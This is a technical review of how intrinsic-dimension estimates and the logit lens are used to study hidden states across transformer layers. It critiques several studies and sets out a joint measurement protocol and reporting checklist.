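Data of known dimension can reveal errors in the code and bias in the estimate. The code should return about 2 for a few thousand points on a flat sheet or a Swiss roll, including after a random rotation into 4,096 dimensions. A result near 1 suggests that the code is mistakenly using squared distances. The bias depends on the number of points, so a test for it should use as many points as the real data. If 10,000 hidden states give an estimate of 20, one can run the same code on Gaussian clouds of 20, 30 and 40 dimensions, with 10,000 points in each. The dimension of the cloud that also gives 20 indicates how large the underestimate could be. This is only a rough guide, because hidden states don't form a Gaussian cloud and the bias also depends on the shape.

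Repeating TwoNN on random subsets of the data shows how the estimate depends on distance, because points in a smaller subset are farther from their neighbours. Facco and colleagues did this on 50,000 points from a plane, with slight noise added in 20 other directions. The estimate was 2 for subsets of about 1,000 points and rose for larger ones, where neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter. On 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, the estimate levelled off at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images. It was higher for the full set, which they attribute to noise.

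If the estimate rises with the number of points, the larger samples may be picking up noise, or the estimator may be underestimating the dimension by less. A level stretch followed by a rise suggests noise, but a slow, steady rise also occurs in clean artificial data of high dimension. With hidden states, thinning the sample also leaves fewer occurrences of each word, so the estimate can shift from reflecting variation within words to reflecting variation between them.

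Close agreement between the estimates from five equal splits of 10,000 shows that the random error is small, but it can't reveal bias, because all five estimates share the same bias.

Gride can estimate intrinsic dimension at several distance scales without discarding any points. The R package *intRinsic* (2021) has one function that thins the data for TwoNN and another that runs Gride over a series of neighbours. If the estimates for two layers or datasets differ at only one scale, a likely explanation is the number of occurrences per word, which is easy to check.

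Janapati and Ji compared TwoNN with Levina-Bickel as a sanity check, and Osman and colleagues repeated their Gride experiment with Levina-Bickel. Agreement makes a coding error less likely, but it is weak evidence against bias, since all three methods depend on ratios of neighbour distances. An estimator that uses other information is a better test. On a 20-dimensional cloud with extreme outliers, Facco and colleagues found that TwoNN gave about 22, while DANCo, a method that was among the best available at the time, gave about 13.

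## Interpreting how estimated dimension changes across layers

Estimating intrinsic dimension at every layer gives a dimension profile, a curve of the estimates against depth. In language models the curve usually rises in the early layers, peaks before or around the middle, and then falls. Some researchers take the peak as a sign that the model has started to represent meaning instead of individual words. Schulte and Rügamer object that the true dimension of hidden states can't rise from one layer to the next, so the peak in the estimates must have another cause.

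### Profiles for proteins, images and text

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, measured profiles in two families of transformers. ESM-2 learns to fill in missing amino acids in proteins, and iGPT learns to predict images one pixel at a time. The researchers averaged all the hidden states for each protein or image into one point, then estimated the dimension of the resulting clouds with TwoNN.

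In ESM-2, the estimated dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 for models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 in all three models and stayed low for more than half of the layers. It rose again near the output, where the model has to recover specific amino acids. The peaks in iGPT were similar, at 25, 28 and 32, but the estimate then fell only to about 22. The two larger iGPT models also had a second, shallower peak.

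The points also changed neighbours most in the early layers. In the first 40% of ESM-2, each layer replaced about half of a protein's nearest neighbours. In the layers that followed, where the estimated dimension was low, the larger models kept more than 90% of the neighbours from one layer to the next. Valeriani and colleagues found that related proteins and images of the same class were more often neighbours once the estimate had fallen. They therefore recommend using the low point of the profile to choose which layer's hidden states to use for other tasks.

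In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) ran 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and the Pile through OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They stored the hidden state at the last position and used 10,000 sequences for each estimate. For every layer, they estimated its intrinsic dimension with Gride at several scales and picked, by eye, a scale where the estimate was stable.

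The estimated dimension was on the order of 10, in a space of 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Every model also had a second peak near the output, which was usually smaller than the first but equally high in OLMo. Cheng and colleagues did not analyse this second peak further. Sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in Pythia and OPT.

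### The case for an abstraction phase

Cheng and colleagues interpret the main peak as the phase in which a model first forms an abstract linguistic representation of the whole input. Two controls show that the peak depends on training and on structured text. Untrained models had no peak, and when the researchers shuffled each corpus before cutting it into sequences, the estimate stayed low in every layer. Shuffling doesn't change how often each word occurs, so the sequences' last words repeat about as often in both versions. The difference therefore can't be explained by repeated words, which Osman and colleagues found affect the estimate.

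To find out whether two layers arrange the sequences in similar ways, Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance:

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^{B}.$$

Here, $A$ and $B$ are two layers, and $r_i^B$ is the rank, by distance from point $i$ in layer $B$, of the point that is nearest to $i$ in layer $A$. With 10,000 points, the result is 0.0002 if every point keeps its nearest neighbour and about 1 if the neighbours in the two layers are unrelated.

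The imbalance from each layer to the first layer was highest around the dimension peak. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation. The imbalance doesn't establish this, because new differences between sequences can change the neighbours without erasing the old information. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, almost all the close neighbours of a hidden state in Osman and colleagues' noun datasets still ended in the same word.

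Classifiers provide more direct evidence of abstraction. Cheng and colleagues trained small networks to recover surface, syntactic and semantic properties of sentences from each layer. They also trained linear classifiers to detect positive film reviews and toxic comments. Performance on the syntactic and semantic properties and both detection tasks went from poor to fair at roughly the dimension peak. This supports the claim that abstract information becomes usable there, but the evidence for that information comes from the classifiers. The dimension estimate only shows that another property of the representations changes at a similar depth.

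The highest-dimensional layers of different models also predicted each other's neighbours, but not those in the input layer or later layers. Noise is unlikely to produce that agreement. But the models probably learned from similar text, so they could share many kinds of structure besides linguistic abstraction.

An earlier start to the peak strongly predicted better language modelling, but this result is less secure because the main comparison covers only five models, which differ in training data and other respects. The start also depends on a convention. Cheng and colleagues end the peak at the nearest inflection point after its maximum and start it where the curve is at the same height before the maximum.

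Cheng and colleagues say that semantic information emerges at the peak in intrinsic dimension, while Valeriani and colleagues say it emerges in the valley that follows. They may disagree because they tested for it differently. Valeriani and colleagues checked whether neighbouring points had the same label, while Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers. A classifier can pick out one informative direction even if variation in many other directions determines which points are neighbours. It could therefore detect semantic information at the peak, even if that information only affects which points are neighbours in later layers.

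The type of model may matter too. ESM-2 is an encoder, which uses context on both sides of a position, while the language models are decoders. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) reports different patterns of anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions, in encoders and decoders. So a result about the geometry of one type may not hold for the other.

*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) compared hidden states with brain scans of people processing language. Layers with a higher estimated dimension tended to predict the brain responses better. The paper offers initial evidence that this comes from how models compose meaning and not from next-word prediction. But a correspondence across layers is limited evidence on its own, because any two quantities that peak in the middle of a network will be correlated.

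### Changes during training

Profiles from several points in training show that the peak is learned and forms differently across models. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, Valeriani and colleagues found an early peak within the first 10,000 training steps, while the later layers still resembled those of an untrained model. The estimate in those layers dropped substantially between steps 10,000 and 30,000. The largest iGPT started with a flat profile, had its first peak by step 130,000, and developed the dip and second peak afterwards.

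In Pythia, by contrast, Cheng and colleagues found that the estimate grew in every layer until the final checkpoint at step 143,000. The profile across layers also became more sharply peaked. Cheng and Antonello divide a model's processing into two phases and report that the first, in which the model composes the meaning of the input, takes up fewer layers as training continues.

These comparisons use the same architecture and kind of data at every checkpoint, so the changes in dimension must come from the weights, but the comparisons don't show which learned property causes the changes. A general rule that training first expands and then compresses representations fits ESM-2 better than Pythia.

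### Sentences that differ in one respect

Baroni and colleagues used the profile to compare matched sentences in six models. One dataset contained sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting", and its counterpart replaced "and" with "that", which nests the second clause inside the first. The two curves overlapped in the early layers and usually separated around the layers where the estimate for ordinary text peaks. From there on, the nested sentences had the higher estimate.

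Another pair of sentence types had a more complicated pattern. People find "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" harder than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The harder sentences had a higher estimated dimension up to the layer where the estimate peaks for ordinary text. After that layer, the easier sentences had the higher estimate in four of the six models, and the curves merged in the other two. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because the easier sentence ends inside a nested clause and the hidden states come from its last word.

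The third comparison was between ambiguous sentences, such as "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", and versions in which "boy" replaces "friend", so that only the mother could have given birth. The ambiguous sentences tended to have slightly higher estimates, but this difference had no clear connection to the peak.

This design is much better than comparing unrelated collections of text because most of the words stay the same. But in all three comparisons, the more complex sentences were also less predictable to the models, so part of the difference in dimension could reflect general unpredictability instead of grammar. The maximum estimate also mostly rose with input length. It was highest for ordinary sequences of 100 words, lower for sentences of 18 words, and lower again for sentences averaging 8 or 13 words. A sentence type therefore has no characteristic dimension to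 compare with another study's figure.

### Why some studies find a dip instead of a peak

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimated intrinsic dimension at each layer of six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Each estimate used about 1,800 hidden states, one for every position in a set of Wikipedia passages. With the TwoNN estimator, dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models, at values from 19.2 to 22.1. The Levina-Bickel estimator gave peaks of 23.1 to 29.8 and final-layer values of 11.2 to 17.4.

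The estimated dimension can therefore rise and fall across layers even without one vector per prompt. The TwoNN peaks fall in a narrow range, which Mabrok takes as evidence that the models have a similar underlying dimension. Clouds with quite different dimensions could also give similar values, because neighbour-based estimates are too low in high dimensions. Mabrok also divides each peak by the number of coordinates and gets 1% to 3%. The peaks barely differ, so the wider models have lower percentages mainly because they have more coordinates.

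The choice of words can affect the shape of a profile as well as its height. In most of Osman and colleagues' datasets, the curve stayed in either a low group or a high group across all layers. But the dataset near the predicted turning point started in the low group and joined the high group by the final layers. In later layers, occurrences of the same word formed less separate clusters, so more of each point's neighbours ended in a different word. Part of the rise comes from this change in which points are neighbours, though anyone who saw only the curve might conclude that the later layers represent more independent properties.

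Studies of hidden states during reasoning report a different pattern. Zhang and colleagues pooled states from answers to mathematics problems and found that the estimated dimension dips in the middle layers. They interpret this dip as a sign of abstraction, whereas Cheng and colleagues interpret a high dimension as a sign of abstraction.

Zhang and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from short sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. They trained classifiers to identify the rule from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested them on a different vocabulary. The classifiers did best in the middle layers, where the words became harder to identify. This is good evidence that the middle layers represent the rule. However, the dimension estimates came from the mathematics answers, so they don't show that representing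 the rule lowers the dimension.

In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) estimated the dimension within a single generated answer. They gave models from four families questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and allowed answers of up to 15,000 tokens. They took the hidden state at the last position as the model generated each token, and treated the states from one answer as one cloud of points. The estimated dimension fell with depth, often to below 10.

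A low estimate in this set-up may have nothing to do with reasoning. If the hidden state changes gradually as the model writes, each state's nearest neighbours will mostly be the states from the steps just before and after it. The cloud of points then resembles a path, and the estimate can approach 1 even if the path turns in many directions.

As a useful control, Ma and colleagues report that weakly structured prompts didn't produce the same stable, compact result. They also shuffled the token order. The shuffling test is informative only if they ran the model again on the shuffled tokens. Reordering only the stored vectors couldn't have changed the estimate, because it doesn't depend on the order of the points.

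| Study | Contents of one cloud | Shape of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | One averaged vector per protein or image | Early peak, then a low stretch or dip |
| Cheng and colleagues | One last-position vector per text | Main peak, then usually a smaller one near the output |
| Mabrok | Every position in running text | Peak in the middle layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Steps from several generated answers | Dip in the middle layers |
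| Ma and colleagues | Steps from one generated answer | Decrease with depth |

Sampling is a likely reason for the different shapes, but the studies also differ in their models, tasks and estimators. None of them compared all five kinds of point cloud using one model and one estimator.

### The argument that the true dimension can't rise

Schulte and Rügamer base their main argument on the pointwise dimension, which describes how the share of data in a ball changes as the ball's radius shrinks to zero. TwoNN, Levina-Bickel and Gride are all designed to estimate it.

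1. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor $L$, so that $\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\|x-y\|$.
2. If a ball of radius $\rho$ surrounds $x$, its image lies within a ball of radius $L\rho$ around $f(x)$. The second ball therefore contains at least as large a share of the data as the first.
3. With $\mu$ for the distribution of the inputs and $\nu$ for that of the outputs, this gives

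$$\frac{\log \nu(B(f(x),L\rho))}{\log (L\rho)} \;\le\; \frac{\log \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log \rho + \log L}.$$

The inequality points this way because the logarithm of a small radius is negative. As $\rho$ approaches zero, $\log L$ becomes negligible, so the dimension at $f(x)$ can't exceed the dimension at $x$. Matrix multiplications, the usual nonlinear functions, norms and residual additions are all Lipschitz, and so is any sequence of them, so the dimension can't rise from layer to layer. The estimates do rise, so they can't equal the true dimension plus a constant error.

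In geometric terms, a Lipschitz function can flatten a sheet into a line, but it can't turn a line into a sheet.

The argument also works if the data lie on several separate surfaces, because it applies to each one. Schulte and Rügamer checked this case with ResNet-34, an image classifier. When they estimated the dimension separately for each image category, the estimates still increased across layers, so mixing categories doesn't explain the increase.

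Self-attention is Lipschitz on bounded inputs, though not on unbounded ones, and prompts up to a fixed length can produce only bounded inputs. Schulte and Rügamer also exclude discontinuous operations, such as the top-k selection that mixture-of-experts models use to choose their MLPs. This exception probably matters little, because a function that is Lipschitz on each of finitely many regions still can't raise the dimension of a set.

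Their other argument, mentioned in the first section, applies only to text, where finite prompts produce a countable set of hidden states. If a hidden state has probability $c > 0$, every ball of radius $r$ around it has probability at least $c$, however small $r$ is. Since $\log c/\log r$ approaches zero as $r$ shrinks, the pointwise dimension is zero at every layer.

### Whether the theorem covers the last position

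The theorem requires each layer's vector to be a function of the previous layer's vector. That holds for an image classifier if the vector is a layer's complete output. It doesn't hold for the last position in a language model, because attention there also uses the hidden states at earlier positions. Schulte and Rügamer describe this dependence, but they still treat a rise in estimated dimension across layers at the last position as contradicting the theorem.

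Suppose that every prompt ends in "Answer:" and that the vectors at earlier positions can vary continuously in five independent ways. At the embedding layer, the last position has the same vector for every prompt, so its dimension is zero. The first layer could use attention to copy this variation into the last position, raising the dimension there from zero to five without any operation violating the Lipschitz condition.

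The dimension of all positions together still couldn't rise. Selecting the last position is a Lipschitz operation, so the last position's dimension at any layer can't exceed that of the complete input. The theorem doesn't prevent it from rising between layers within that limit. The same applies to the vision transformers that Schulte and Rügamer tested, which used a special position that starts with the same vector for every image and collects information from the other positions.

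The countability argument doesn't have this gap, because each position can have only countably many hidden states. So for text, it still follows that the estimates don't track the true pointwise dimension. But the true dimension would be zero for both trained and untrained models, and for both normal and shuffled text, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't help compare them.

### A strip that seems to gain a dimension

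The estimates can still describe the cloud at the distances that the sample covers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and we can't tell from a sample of 10,000 whether the full set is countable. The beads on the wire in the first section are also countable, but we can usefully describe them as one-dimensional at distances larger than the gaps between them.

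Suppose 100 points lie at random on a flat strip 1 unit long and 0.001 units wide. Nearest neighbours are typically about 0.005 units apart along the strip, several times its width. The distance between neighbours therefore comes almost entirely from the long direction, and TwoNN gives an estimate close to 1.

If we stretch the strip's width by a factor of 1,000, the same 100 points fill a square, where nearest neighbours are typically about 0.05 units apart and differ in both directions. TwoNN now estimates a dimension of about 2. The true dimension is 2 in both cases, since the strip and the square are both surfaces. Stretching the strip is Lipschitz, with $L = 1000$, and so is shrinking the square back into a strip.

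The example supports Schulte and Rügamer's point that the error isn't constant, since the estimate was too low by about 1 before the stretch and roughly correct afterwards. But the rise in the estimate also reflects a real change, because differences in width were negligible before the stretch and became as large as differences in length. If a layer amplifies small differences between prompts in this way, the change could affect what later layers compute.

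With 100,000 points on the original strip, nearest neighbours would be about 0.00005 units apart, and TwoNN would give an estimate close to 2 without any stretching. An estimate therefore describes the point cloud at a particular sampling density. Osman and colleagues cite Schulte and Rügamer's objection without answering it, but their own results fit this interpretation, since Gride's estimate for a single noun dataset depends on the scale.

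Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator should never show a rise in dimension across Lipschitz layers. To meet this requirement, the estimator would have to return 2 for 100 points on the strip, even though the strip is a thousand times longer than it is wide. But on real hidden states, a method that sensitive could also count rounding errors as dimensions.

### Neighbour distances, vector length and entropy

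Schulte and Rügamer also investigated why the estimates rise. In the early layers of Llama, Mistral and Pythia, distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratios moved towards 1 and the estimate rose. In later layers, distances to farther neighbours grew slightly faster, and the estimate fell a little.

The TwoNN estimate stays the same if all distances grow by the same factor, but rises if they grow by the same amount. Suppose a typical point has its two nearest neighbours at distances of 1.00 and 1.10. Doubling both distances leaves their ratio at 1.10, while adding 2 to each gives 3.00 and 3.10, with a ratio of 1.03. If these were the median ratios, the estimate would be about 7 in the first case and 21 in the second. A layer could increase distances by similar amounts if it added differences between prompts in directions unrelated to the existing ones.

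Every layer has the same number of coordinates, so that number can't explain why the estimated dimension changes. The average cosine similarity between prompts also stayed roughly constant. Vector length grew along with the neighbour distances, and Schulte and Rügamer think longer vectors are a likely cause of the larger distances. But length can't fully explain the changes in estimated dimension, because making every vector longer by the same factor doesn't change the ratios between neighbour distances. In the image classifiers they tested, vectors tended to get shorter with depth, yet the estimated dimension still rose and fell.

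Vector length has a larger effect on some other measures. Ma and colleagues found that low dimension alone didn't reliably predict reasoning performance, so they also calculated an "information volume":

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{T}ZZ^{\top}\right),$$

where $Z$ contains the $T$ centred hidden states of one answer and $d$ is the number of coordinates. This volume grew with depth, which they interpret as an increase in useful information. But if an answer varies strongly in 100 directions, doubling the length of every centred vector adds about 69 to $V$ without adding any information. Part of the increase may therefore come from longer vectors.

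The combined score, which uses $V$ and two dimension estimates, had rank correlations above 0.9 with benchmark results. The factor $d$ makes $V$ larger in wider models, so these correlations may partly reflect model size.

Spectral entropy, which measures how evenly variance is spread over linear directions, matches the profiles better than vector length does. Schulte and Rügamer found that it rose and fell with the estimated dimension in the three language models, the vision transformers and the image classifiers. In the strip example, the effective number of directions, $e^S$, also rises from almost exactly 1 to 2. When variance spreads over more directions, two points are less likely to be close in all of them, and the nearest neighbours are at more similar distances.

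The match doesn't mean entropy can replace the neighbour-based estimate. Entropy has no neighbourhood scale, so it gives one value even when Gride's estimates for the same cloud differ greatly between small and large scales. Like the other linear measures, it also ignores curvature.

One could test the explanation by replacing each layer's hidden states with random Gaussian points that have the same variance in every direction. If these points produced the same profile, the variances alone would be enough to explain it. A difference would suggest curvature, clusters or some other departure from a Gaussian shape.

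### Which statements about a profile hold up

Comparisons of estimated dimension are most reliable when the point clouds have the same number of points, come from the same or closely matched prompts, and are measured with the same estimator and scale. For example, a trained model's estimate might be higher at layer 10 than an untrained model's, or nested clauses might raise the estimate in later layers. Such claims can hold even if the estimate doesn't equal a true dimension, but they require checks for repeated words, dominant coordinates and differences in prompt length. Reporting spectral entropy alongside the estimate shows whether a linear measure gives the same result.

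It is reasonable to describe a peak by its location if it stays at the same layer when the scale and the sample change. Calling the peak the start of abstraction requires separate evidence, such as results from the classifiers that Cheng and colleagues trained. The height of the estimate isn't enough, because Zhang and colleagues found a dip and associate abstraction with a low value.

Any finite set of hidden states lies on some smooth curve, so the points alone don't determine how many variables the model uses. An estimate of 20 therefore doesn't mean that the layer uses 20 variables. A layer could also raise the estimate from 15 to 20 by making existing differences larger, as in the strip example, so the rise doesn't mean that the layer has created five new features.

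Using the estimate as a literal count can also lead to large errors in later calculations. Mabrok derives a lower bound on the error in representing a $k$-dimensional surface with a vocabulary of $N$ tokens. The bound is proportional to $N^{-2/k}$, so halving it requires a vocabulary $2^{k/2}$ times as large. That factor is about 1,000 when $k = 20$, which is close to the measured peaks, and about 33 million when $k = 50$.

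## Running both measurements on the same model

The logit lens and the dimension estimators can use the same stored hidden states, so running both takes little more computation than running one. LLM-Microscope includes both tools, but Razzhigaev and colleagues report no dimension values, so their paper doesn't test whether the two measurements are related. A different paper with a similar name, *LLM Microscope: What Model Internals Reveal About Answer Correctness and Context Utilization* (2025), uses the entropy, token rank and cross-entropy of lens readouts as inputs to a classifier that estimates whether an answer is correct.

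### A protocol for one model

These steps assume an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, such as Llama-3.1-8B.

1. Collect 10,000 different passages of ordinary text, all with the same number of tokens, and count how often each final token occurs.
2. Run the model once on each passage and store the hidden state at the last position after every layer, before the final norm. In 32-bit precision, this takes about 5 GB.
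3. Apply the logit lens to every stored vector and check the last layer against the model's own logits. For each layer, calculate the entropy of the readout and its KL divergence from the final output, $D(p^L\,\|\,p^l)$.
4. Run Gride on the same vectors at $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and plot all six curves.
5. Centre the vectors and calculate their spectral entropy.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on five separate subsets of 2,000 passages.
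7. Shuffle the words of the whole collection, cut the result into passages of the same length, and repeat steps 2 to 5.
8. Do the same with the original passages and an untrained copy of the model, using several sets of random weights.

The KL values need a baseline, such as a constant guess equal to the model's final distribution averaged over all the passages. Suppose this guess has an average KL divergence of 6 bits from the final outputs, and the layer-12 readouts average 9 bits. The layer-12 readouts then predict the output worse than a guess that ignores the text. A layer can count as readable if its readouts have a lower average divergence than the constant guess. Entropy can't replace this comparison, because a lens that confidently returns "the" for every passage also has low entropy.

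The subsets in step 6 should not overlap. A standard bootstrap, which draws 10,000 points with replacement, would fail because about 63% of the drawn points would have an exact copy in the sample, at a distance of zero.

The two controls matter as much for the lens curves as for the dimension profile. In any model, KL divergence from the final output reaches zero at the last layer, even if the weights are random. A falling curve is therefore evidence of learning only if it differs from the untrained model's curve. A full-sized dimension peak in either control is a reason to check the code, since Cheng and colleagues found no such peak in their controls.

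Spectral entropy usually follows the dimension profile, as Schulte and Rügamer found, so agreement between the two shouldn't count as two independent results.

### A joint study of multiple-choice questions

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) ran both measurements on open models with up to 13 billion parameters from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Phi, Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia families. They report using 28 models, but they list 29.

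The experiments used ten multiple-choice datasets with 872 to 7,600 questions each. The tasks were to identify news topics (AG News), judge sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes and SST2), recognise grammatical sentences (CoLA), answer exam questions in four subject groups (MMLU), and choose a likely cause or effect (COPA and COLD). Each prompt listed two or four lettered options and ended in "Answer:", so the correct next token was a letter.

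To find the answer at each layer, they applied the final norm and the unembedding to the hidden state at the last position and used the probabilities of the option letters. They estimated the dimension of both the hidden states and the MLP outputs. Their main estimator was Gride with the 20th and 40th neighbours. TwoNN and two versions of Levina-Bickel gave similar trends.

The dimension of the MLP outputs rose in the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. On COPA, the fall coincided with a rise in accuracy. On the MMLU science questions, the dimension curve was flatter, but the sharpest rise in accuracy still came after the peak. Joshi and colleagues suggest that models compress information just before their predictions settle on an answer, though they describe the evidence as correlational.

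The sharp peak and the accuracy curve describe different vectors. The peak is in the dimension of the MLP outputs, which are added to the residual stream, while the accuracy comes from the hidden states, whose dimension changed more gradually. The dimension of the MLP outputs can fall even if that of the hidden states doesn't. To link a readout to compression, one should compare it with the dimension of the same vectors.

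It is also unclear whether the peak depends on the model being able to answer correctly. The main text describes a peak only where accuracy rises well above chance, but the appendix describes the same shape in all the experiments on these datasets, and the smaller GPT-2 models scored close to chance on most of them. If those models also have the peak, it can't be a sign that a model has found the answer.

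In a second set of experiments, Joshi and colleagues gave Pythia models arithmetic questions without answer options. In the larger models, accuracy began to rise just after the dimension of the hidden states reached a low point, instead of after a peak. The link between answers and a peak in dimension therefore doesn't hold across their experiments.

### Dimension values and accuracy

Across all the experiments, the estimated dimension ranged from about 5 to 38 (the main text gives the maximum as 37). Joshi and colleagues compare this with ambient dimensions of 768 to 4,096, though the models they list have ambient dimensions of 128 to 5,120. Mabrok's peaks also fall between about 5 and 38.

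Intrinsic dimension estimates from different datasets are hard to compare because the datasets vary so much in size. With the same estimator setting, the 40 nearest neighbours make up nearly 5% of the points on SST2 but about 0.5% on AG News.

The intrinsic dimension of the last layer's MLP output was usually lower when the prompt had more worked examples. Joshi and colleagues also say that larger models tend to have a lower dimension in the last layer. But in their tables, the largest GPT-2 model had a higher dimension than the smallest on all nine tasks listed, though neither model answered well.

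They then tested whether the dimension of the last MLP output was related to accuracy. The table shows the Pearson correlations for the six Llama models and for all models that beat the baseline.

| Dataset | Six Llama models | All models above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| AG News | −0.71 | −0.28 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| MMLU, other subjects | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| COPA | −0.36 | −0.02 |
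| MMLU, science | −0.31 | 0.04 |
| COLD | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| MMLU, social sciences | −0.08 | 0.25 |
| MMLU, humanities | −0.02 | −0.09 |

All nine correlations for the Llama models are negative, so models with a lower dimension tended to be more accurate. But with only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the nine is that strong. The three strongest correlations also depend heavily on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had the lowest dimension and the highest accuracy on those tasks. Without it, the published figures give correlations between −0.41 and −0.46.

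Joshi and colleagues conclude that last-layer dimension is a very weak guide to accuracy, and write that the correlation disappears across all models above the baseline. That is true of COPA and MMLU, but the correlations for COLD and the two sentiment datasets are still strong. A model's last-layer dimension alone is not enough to predict how well it will do on a new task.

### What agreement between the curves can show

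If the dimension profile and the lens curve change at the same layers, together they describe more fully where the model's hidden states change. This overlap doesn't show that one change caused the other, or that both have the same cause.

A high correlation across about 30 layers is easy to get by chance. Each layer adds to the previous hidden state, so neighbouring layers tend to have similar values and are not independent observations. If two unrelated curves each take a random step up or down at every layer, their correlation over 32 layers has a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, compared with 0.18 for 32 independent pairs of values. Correlating the changes between neighbouring layers instead of the values themselves reduces this problem.

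A flexible rule also makes it easy to match a peak to a jump in accuracy by chance. Joshi and colleagues describe dimension peaks at or slightly before the point where the model commits to an answer. If the peak and the commitment each fell at random within the middle 16 layers, the commitment would come at the peak or up to four layers later 27% of the time. Even if the peak consistently came first, the two could be unrelated. In the models that Singh and colleagues tested, answer letters appeared about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and dimension usually peaks earlier than that.

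A stronger test compares prompts at a single layer. For example, one could sort the passages by how close their layer-16 readouts are to the final output, then estimate the dimension of the closest 2,000 and of the farthest 2,000. The two groups should have the same mix of final tokens. Depth can't explain a difference between them, because all the vectors come from layer 16. The passages may still differ in other ways, such as how predictable they are, and only an intervention could show whether dimension affects the readout's closeness to the final output, or the reverse.

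### Reading the two curves together

Each layer can be described by whether its logit lens readout is readable and whether its estimated intrinsic dimension is rising or falling. A change in dimension should count only if it appears at several scales and is larger than the differences between subsets of the data.

| Readout | Dimension | What one can conclude | Tempting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
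| Unreadable | Rising | The states vary in more ways at the measured distances, and the output head can't yet predict the output from them | The model is forming abstract ideas that it can't yet put into words |
| Unreadable | Falling | The states vary in fewer ways at these distances, but may still contain what later layers need | The model has discarded information |
| Readable | Rising | The output head can already predict the output fairly well, while the states gain other variation | The model is reconsidering its answer |
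| Readable | Falling | The output head can predict the output fairly well, and the states vary in fewer ways at these distances | Compression made the model decide |

The choice of lens affects whether a layer is readable but not its intrinsic dimension. An unreadable layer where the dimension is rising may therefore contain concepts, but evidence for them has to come from another lens or a classifier.

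If the intrinsic dimension falls at a layer where the logit lens output is unreadable, the cause may be a few dominant coordinates that first appear there. Repeating the estimate without those coordinates would help check this.

When the dimension rises at a readable layer, the new variation may have little effect on the output. One can check this by removing the directions that affect the logits most and estimating the dimension again. If it still rises, at least part of the new variation lies outside those directions.

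A drop in intrinsic dimension at a layer where the logit lens output is readable is the pattern most likely to look like a decision. In a multiple-choice task, the late hidden states may form a separate cluster for each answer letter. Each point's neighbours would then all share its letter, so the estimate would no longer include differences between letters and could fall for that reason alone. Estimating the dimension separately for each letter would test this explanation.

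### What to report

Joshi and colleagues' released code is a safer starting point for a replication than the formulas in their paper. They print the Gride log-likelihood with $n_2-n_1+1$, but the density they give implies $n_2-n_1-1$. With the 20th and 40th neighbours, using the printed version would make the estimates about 15% too high. Their Levina-Bickel formula also lacks the final inversion.

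A report on both measurements should state:

- the exact model and checkpoint, and how the layers are numbered (Zhang and colleagues, for example, write $h_l$ for the state that enters layer $l$, not the one that leaves it)
- whether the vectors are hidden states, attention outputs or MLP outputs, and which token position they come from
- the prompts, their number and length, and how often each final token occurs
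- the type of lens, its treatment of the final norm, and whether the probabilities cover the full vocabulary or only certain answers
- the order and units of the KL divergence
- the dimension estimator, every scale used, the distance metric, the number of points, and any points or coordinates left out
- the results for separate subsets, shuffled text and untrained models
- the values at every layer, and whether the rule for matching the two curves was chosen before or after seeing them
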